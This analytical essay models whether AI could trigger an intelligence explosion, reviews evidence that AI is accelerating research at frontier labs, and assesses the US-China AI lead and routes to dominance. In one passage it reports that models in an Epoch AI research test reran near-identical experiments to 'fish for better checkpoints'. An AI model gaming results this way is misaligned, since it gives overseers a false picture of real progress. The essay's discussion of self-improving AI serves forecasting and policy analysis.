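With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first, here a little under four years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. The acceleration is slight at first, and the second doubling takes only about three weeks less than the first. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so software keeps improving but efficiency never becomes infinite.

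Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. A higher value is easier to defend when the researchers are AIs, because better software can make each one smarter as well as cheaper to run.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must end the accelerating case. After the twentieth doubling, the next one would have to take less than two weeks under the equation, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Any task also needs some minimum amount of calculation, however clever the program, and β should rise as software approaches that minimum. A bomb's chain reaction stops for a comparable reason, because its heat blows the uranium apart and k falls below 1. Most of the fuel is left unused, and the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium. An intelligence explosion would also have to stop somewhere, but that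 is little comfort because it might stop only after a thousandfold improvement.

### Fast progress below the critical point

The ratio λ/β corresponds to k. If research effort rises permanently by 1%, software eventually becomes about λ/β per cent better than it would have been. When AI does the research, better software also increases research effort, which leads to further improvement. At a ratio of 0.7, the successive gains are 1%, 0.7%, 0.49% and so on, which add up to about 3.3%. At 1.2, they are 1%, 1.2%, 1.44% and so on, and the sum grows without limit.

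At 0.7, AI could speed up AI research several times over without reaching a critical point. Companies buy more chips every year, which pushes the process from outside. If the stock of chips keeps growing at a steady rate, handing all the research to AI makes long-run software progress about 3.3 times as fast as it would be with a human research effort growing at that rate, and the pace then holds steady. Similarly, a lump of uranium just short of critical multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1−k). The speed-up in AI research would fade if companies stopped buying chips.

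### When experiments need chips

In the model so far, more AI researchers produce more research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. With a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, they would have far more ideas than they could test.

Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of one times the square root of the other (economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function). Doubling S then raises R by only 41%. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the exponent in the growth equation drops from 0.2 to −0.4, so each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. Growth is no longer explosive, even though ideas are no harder to find than before. For it to be explosive again, λ would have to be more than twice β.

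The square roots make takeoff easier in one way, because they imply that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If it can't, R hits a ceiling, and every further discovery makes the next one harder without adding any research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which version is right. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, thinking can replace compute and an explosion needs only λ greater than β. If it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling and an explosion needs a negative β, meaning discoveries get easier as software improves. They find a negative β implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion on its own.

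Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and thinking look like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments nearly as large as the latest frontier model instead of raw compute. Frontier models had grown so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

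The same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. The headcounts include sales staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance.

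Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident that an explosion is possible. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that the returns to software research are probably high enough, and that AI researchers could get round a shortage of chips with smaller and better-chosen experiments. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson estimated that the ratio λ/β would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a middle value of about 1.2. In 2024, Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, tried to measure the same returns from the history of several kinds of software. It got a figure a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for programs that recognise images. Whitfill and Wu describe this evidence as imperfect and mixed.

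More recent work has shifted the disagreement but not settled it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an explosion. It finds that software alone could not drive one if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. It also cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which AI speeds up chip design and manufacture as well as software. The supply of compute is then no longer fixed, and fast enough automation of both hardware and software could in principle overcome the bottlenecks. That route would probably be slower because it depends on manufacturing chips.

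*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the chips that run AI researchers, the chips that run their experiments and the chips that train the next model. A shortage of any of them could slow the loop, and so could a shortage of people if AI can do only some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the shortage of people. In its model, better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for them would slow the loop.

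### How much of the research AI does

In the models, AI does all the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how close it had come to this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic argues there that the public needs to see how far AI is building its own successors. By its estimate, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

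The company rated AI's role in the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means level 4, at which Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none reached level 5.

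According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model could consistently misjudge its own contribution, so the rise from 1% to 26% is probably more reliable than the 26% itself.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit, set by the part you can't speed up, Amdahl's law. Real gains could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, since people have to check what it produces.

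*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do AI research without human researchers. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match its result fully, so the models had trouble carrying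 out an idea as well as coming up with one.

A trial with human judges had a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

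These are small trials (one technique and two papers), and they used models that companies had already released. AI is also improving quickly at the parts it can do. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) cites measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. Measured by how long a skilled person would need, these tasks grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Many research decisions are of this kind, so an AI that kept improving at them would remove one of the main reasons for keeping people involved in the research.

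### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

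More chips don't explain it. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and it puts about 80% of the present speed-up down to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A wave of hiring or a big discovery could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's view that such causes can't explain why it has lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI that builds better AI.)

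Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI does best, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

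Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that they had not.

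Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both thinking and experiments. Under the square-root formula, the thinking must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Discoveries have also become harder, so Cotra guesses that the thinking must now be about ten times as fast.

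In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That matches Cotra's figure, but METR treats the employees' answers as very weak evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on the square roots. If experiments limited research more strictly than the square roots imply, no amount of extra thinking would double the pace. METR's finding therefore counts against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra thinking achieves almost nothing, at least at the level of AI help Anthropic has used so far. METR also saw no shortage of experiment compute that would halt progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion.

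None of this shows whether λ is larger than β, because research effort jumps when AI takes over work that people used to do, and that speeds up progress either way. With λ at 0.7, a tenfold jump in effort makes progress five times as fast at first. After that, if the stock of chips stays fixed, the pace falls with λ at 0.7 but keeps rising with λ at 1.2. Anthropic is still in the middle of the jump, so its data can't yet show whether the pace will later fall or rise.

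### A moment, a feedback or a faster pace

Company leaders speak as if the question were settled. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", though he added that scientists using AI were only a "larval version" of self-improvement, as Kahn reports in *Past the event horizon?* (2025). By 2026 he had dropped that caution, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word for the point at which machines speed up their own evolution. Elon Musk said much the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in its "foothills".

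These men know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also need investors to believe that their companies are close to something enormous. Axios points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. When OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, it cautioned that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

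"Takeoff" can mean at least three things. It can mean a single moment after which capability shoots up in days, as "nuclear explosion" suggests. It can mean a feedback loop that builds over months or years, with each generation of models arriving sooner than the last. It can also mean progress that speeds up and then stays at its new pace.

The evidence so far shows gradual change, with no single moment of takeoff. AI's share of the work at Anthropic rose over half a year, and the company's pace doubled over about a year while people stayed in charge. Change was even more gradual in an early experiment in self-modification. In 2025 a team from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tests. After eighty generations, its score on one test had risen from 20% to 50%. In a nuclear chain reaction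 where each fission triggers two more (k = 2), eighty generations release enough energy to destroy a city. The comparison is a little unfair, because a test score can't go above 100% and the underlying AI model stayed the same, but the experiment shows that a program can improve itself without runaway growth.

Much of the public evidence fits progress that is faster than before but steady. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four public measures of AI capability. A pair of straight lines fitted three of them best, with newer "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. A pair of straight lines means that progress moved to a higher speed rather than continuing to speed up, although some accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well.

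The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a feedback loop. AI seems to cause most of the speed-up, and its contribution has grown over time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees' estimates of their own speed-up doubled within a few months, though the polls are as weak as evidence for the trend as they are for the size of the speed-up. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The most reasonable reading is that a feedback loop has begun, that it operates over months, and that it still relies on people and a growing supply of chips. Whether it would keep accelerating without them is unknown. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, compute limits the pace.

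### Where the comparison with fission breaks down

Physicists can calculate k from the size, shape and density of the material and the measured chances that a neutron will split a nucleus, stick in one without splitting it, or escape. They can also approach the critical point safely. As Fermi's team built the Chicago reactor layer by layer, they measured how strongly it multiplied stray neutrons and used the readings to predict which layer would take k past 1.

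AI researchers have nothing like this for λ and β. They estimate both from a few years in which people did the research, then apply the estimates to a future in which AI does it. The values differ between chess programs and image recognition, and they may change as AI improves or as the easy discoveries run out. Uranium nuclei, by contrast, are all alike, and the eightieth generation of fissions follows the same rules as the first. Even S is hard to measure, since Epoch's fourth index showed no acceleration over a period when the others showed one.

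Davidson and Houlden's range for λ/β, from 0.4 to 3.6, is too wide to show whether AI capability would take off. At the low end, the process dies out after a few rounds, and at the high end it multiplies faster than the bomb with k = 2.

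## Could one country keep its lead and turn it into dominance?

Even if AI begins to improve itself quickly in one country, the breakthrough argument holds only if that country stays ahead of its rivals (step 3) and turns its lead into power over them (step 4). The United States is ahead today, and several organisations have tried to measure its lead over China.

### How far ahead the United States is

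Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested so far, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

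CAISI's method comes from the study of school exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ−θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks how long ago American models had the same ability. Its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and a leading American model show that the choice of tests matters a great deal.

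| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model score nearly the same in mathematics, but that test is too easy to separate them. The gap is wide on the private tests, perhaps because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. The overall scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

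Other figures sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Index takes this figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models score around 1,500 there, so 2.7% is about 40 points, enough for the American model to win about 56% of the votes. Voters often can't tell a good answer from a very good one, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the same 56% split between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini.

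Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese AI at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't convert to a fixed number of months, and a change of method can shift them suddenly. In August, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each scored 60 points with the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. By late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot's newer model is unlikely to be that much worse than its older one. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do badly,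 including one of how often a model makes things up. American companies had also released stronger models in the meantime, so some of the wider gap is real.

Headlines swing even more. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Government testers then tried the model on hacking tasks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models.

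Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7. The lag is eight months if counted from the last American record below that score, set in October 2025, and seven if counted from the first above it, set in November. CAISI estimated six months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so the answer depends on whether one counts from the nearest model above, the nearest below, or a smooth line through them all.

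Still, estimates of the lag in months agree fairly well. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At the start of December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months. According to Tom's Hardware, it could now grow to nine.

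### What a few months are worth

If the inputs to AI (compute and better algorithms taken together) grow G-fold a year, a country with a lead of m months has G^(m/12) times its rival's inputs. A six-month lead therefore means about three times the inputs if they grow tenfold a year, and ten times if they grow a hundredfold.

Inputs are now growing closer to tenfold a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese labs, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. If both figures are right, inputs are growing about 13-fold a year, and a seven-month lead means having a little over four times the inputs.

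Four times the inputs doesn't make a model four times as good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is clearly better, but it's hard to see how a country with it could dominate one with GPT-5.

Faster progress could change that by widening the gap between leader and follower. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1 in the growth equation, a seven-month lead starts as a roughly twofold difference in software efficiency and grows to tenfold by the time the leader completes ten doublings. This assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader.

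### How a lead leaks

Followers learn a lot from the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another to stay out of the wind. The Chinese labs can copy methods that American labs have already tested, and buy training data months later for much less money.

Knowing that a method works helps rivals reproduce it. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a lab that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to make progress.

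Published research and open weights save followers most of that work. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the method, and most Chinese labs now publish their weights. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family and thinks this openness helps China stay near the frontier with limited compute. American companies can study the same models, so knowledge also flows from China to the United States.

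The most disputed leak is distillation, in which a developer prompts a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that stealing a model's parameters requires getting past the company's security, whereas distillation needs only the access customers have. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill this way, others can distil it from that developer's model.

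The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of compute should set it back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people overstate the effect. He accepts that a frontier model's answers are a good way to start training a reasoning model, but denies that they drive most Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the method helps enormously with some skills and much less with others. The 6.5-month estimate relies on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's training of smaller models on R1's answers, so it could easily be wrong by several months.

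Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but at present most of it flows towards America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. It also reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

A rival could close the whole gap in a day by stealing the leading country's best model. Even a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable drive. No one has publicly shown that China has stolen a frontier model, but in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

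### What protects a lead

Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites people in the Chinese industry who say Huawei's processors are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia's chips, which they rent through partners outside China. The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on these rentals, and the Chinese lab Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

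CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits these restrictions with helping to produce a seven-month American lead. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, though it is asking the government to hold back its own competitors. Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs but have also pushed Chinese firms to build lasting substitutes. According to congressional projections, China will make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, in 2028.

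Companies can also make their models harder to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market where resellers of access to Claude sometimes sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies also can't hide everything from customers who use their models to write software, because many of the model's actions take place on the customer's own computer.

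Keeping a model private stops customers from distilling it. American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. Comparisons of released models therefore miss part of the American lead, about two months of it by ChinaTalk's guess. A private model earns nothing from customers, but it can still speed up its owner's research. If an intelligence explosion began inside one company, rivals might have little to copy until it was well under way.

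China may become more secretive too. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because hackers might use them, and Graylin and colleagues cite press reports that Beijing was considering limiting exports of China's most capable models.

The American lead is also divided among several competing companies. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within half a point of each other. To use the national lead, a government would have to pick one company, merge them, or persuade them to share.

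*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times China's compute, and considers the possibility that China could pool its chips while American companies couldn't. If four American companies split the US compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times China's combined total. Pooling would be difficult for Beijing too, though, because Chinese companies and cities also compete with each other.

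Step 3 therefore holds only in a weak form. America has stayed ahead since 2023, but its rivals have stayed close behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America. If America could cut off most of what China gets from it, the American lead might double. The lead could also grow if labs with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers, which Epoch AI calls a wildcard for the next few years.

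### What dominance would require

When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a very high standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why the case for racing depends on the winner gaining dominance. If the winner can't dominate the losers, the losers can still catch up, and coming second is far less frightening. Most accounts of how AI could bring such an advantage rely on hacking, disabling nuclear weapons, or economic growth.

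A country with much better AI could find flaws in its rivals' software faster than they could repair them, and perhaps shut down power grids, banks and military communications. On a test of building attacks on the software inside Google's Chrome browser, CAISI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview a score of 57.

But a country that shut down a rival's computers still wouldn't control the rival. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Attackers also reveal their methods when they use them. Defenders can search their own code with AI, and a rival seven months behind would have good tools for that. To be decisive, hacking would have to disable nearly everything at once, for long enough that the attacker could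 take control by other means.

**Disabling nuclear weapons.** A rival that can still destroy your cities can refuse your orders, so a country seeking dominance would have to disable its rivals' nuclear forces or defend against them. In theory, AI could help it find submarines and mobile missile launchers, break into command systems, or guide missile defences.

An attack meant to disarm a rival must work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%, and one surviving missile could kill a million people. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, the chance of complete success rises to 90%, but few leaders would accept a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. Disabling the command network could stop every launcher at once, but nobody could test that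 in advance.

*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, similarly argues that AI would struggle to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and that the defending side would respond with decoys and other countermeasures. Some responses would be dangerous, such as preparing to launch missiles at the first warning of an attack. China had around 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and was adding more. Even if an AI could design new sensors in a week, a country would still need factories to build them and ships or satellites to carry them, and rivals would probably notice.

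**Economic growth.** Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a leading country might become dominant without attacking anyone. If AI and robots can do almost all work, a larger economy can build more of them and so grow faster. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by about 80%, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. If both had grown at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. The leader could eventually produce nearly everything in the world, including nearly all the weapons.

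The example works only if the two economies share almost nothing. Britain industrialised first, but by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates it produced only about 9% of the world's output in 1870, partly because other countries bought its machines and copied them. Robots and power stations also take time to build, and land and minerals run short however good the software becomes.

Companies also tend to be slow to adopt new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity paid off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will also take decades to change most of the economy.

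The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how such delays affect the balance of power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He looked at three industrial revolutions and found that the countries that gained most had spread a general technology through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many industries. A century later Japan led in several electronics industries but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

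By Ding's measure, a country may do quite well in second place in AI, because a cheap model that is several months old is good enough for most ordinary work. For *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, October 2026), Bloomberg Businessweek journalists asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models.

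Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could redesign factories and retrain staff would remove some of that delay, but we can't tell from his cases how much. Growth is still the most plausible route to dominance because it doesn't depend on one perfect attack, though it would probably take years and give rivals time to respond.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

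The United States had a bigger lead in nuclear weapons after 1945 than any country has in AI today. For four years, it was the only country with atomic bombs.

The United States had few atomic bombs in the first years after the Second World War. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counts two in the stockpile at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The army stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers, all based at Roswell in New Mexico, could carry them. President Truman didn't learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947, when the civilian officials who had taken it over from the army told him.

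The atomic monopoly gave American diplomats surprisingly little leverage. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. The West flew food and coal into the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

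The bomb may have helped discourage a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and it let the United States bring most of its army home. It's hard to know how much difference the bomb made, because an exhausted Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial output by 30% to 40%, but didn't expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender.

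A few Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but Truman refused. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the nuclear monopoly, so the modest American gains don't prove that a monopoly can never bring dominance.

The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. General Groves had predicted that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years, and the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The US government had also published a general account of the project in August 1945, and the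 bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work.

The main Soviet bottleneck was uranium, much as China's main bottleneck now is advanced chips. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and their leading bomb designer, Yulii Khariton, later said this saved about a year. The American stockpile did not reach about 300 bombs until 1950, after the country's nuclear monopoly had ended.

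Unlike an atomic bomb, which can't help anyone build more bombs, AI already helps people build better AI. Software also spreads as fast as computers can run it, so an AI leader might avoid the kind of scarcity the United States faced in its first years of nuclear superiority, when it had 13 bombs and 30 aircraft. But an AI leader today starts with a rival only months behind, and that rival already has nuclear weapons.

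### Would rivals let it happen?

A country that feared domination by a rival's AI could try to stop the rival first. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

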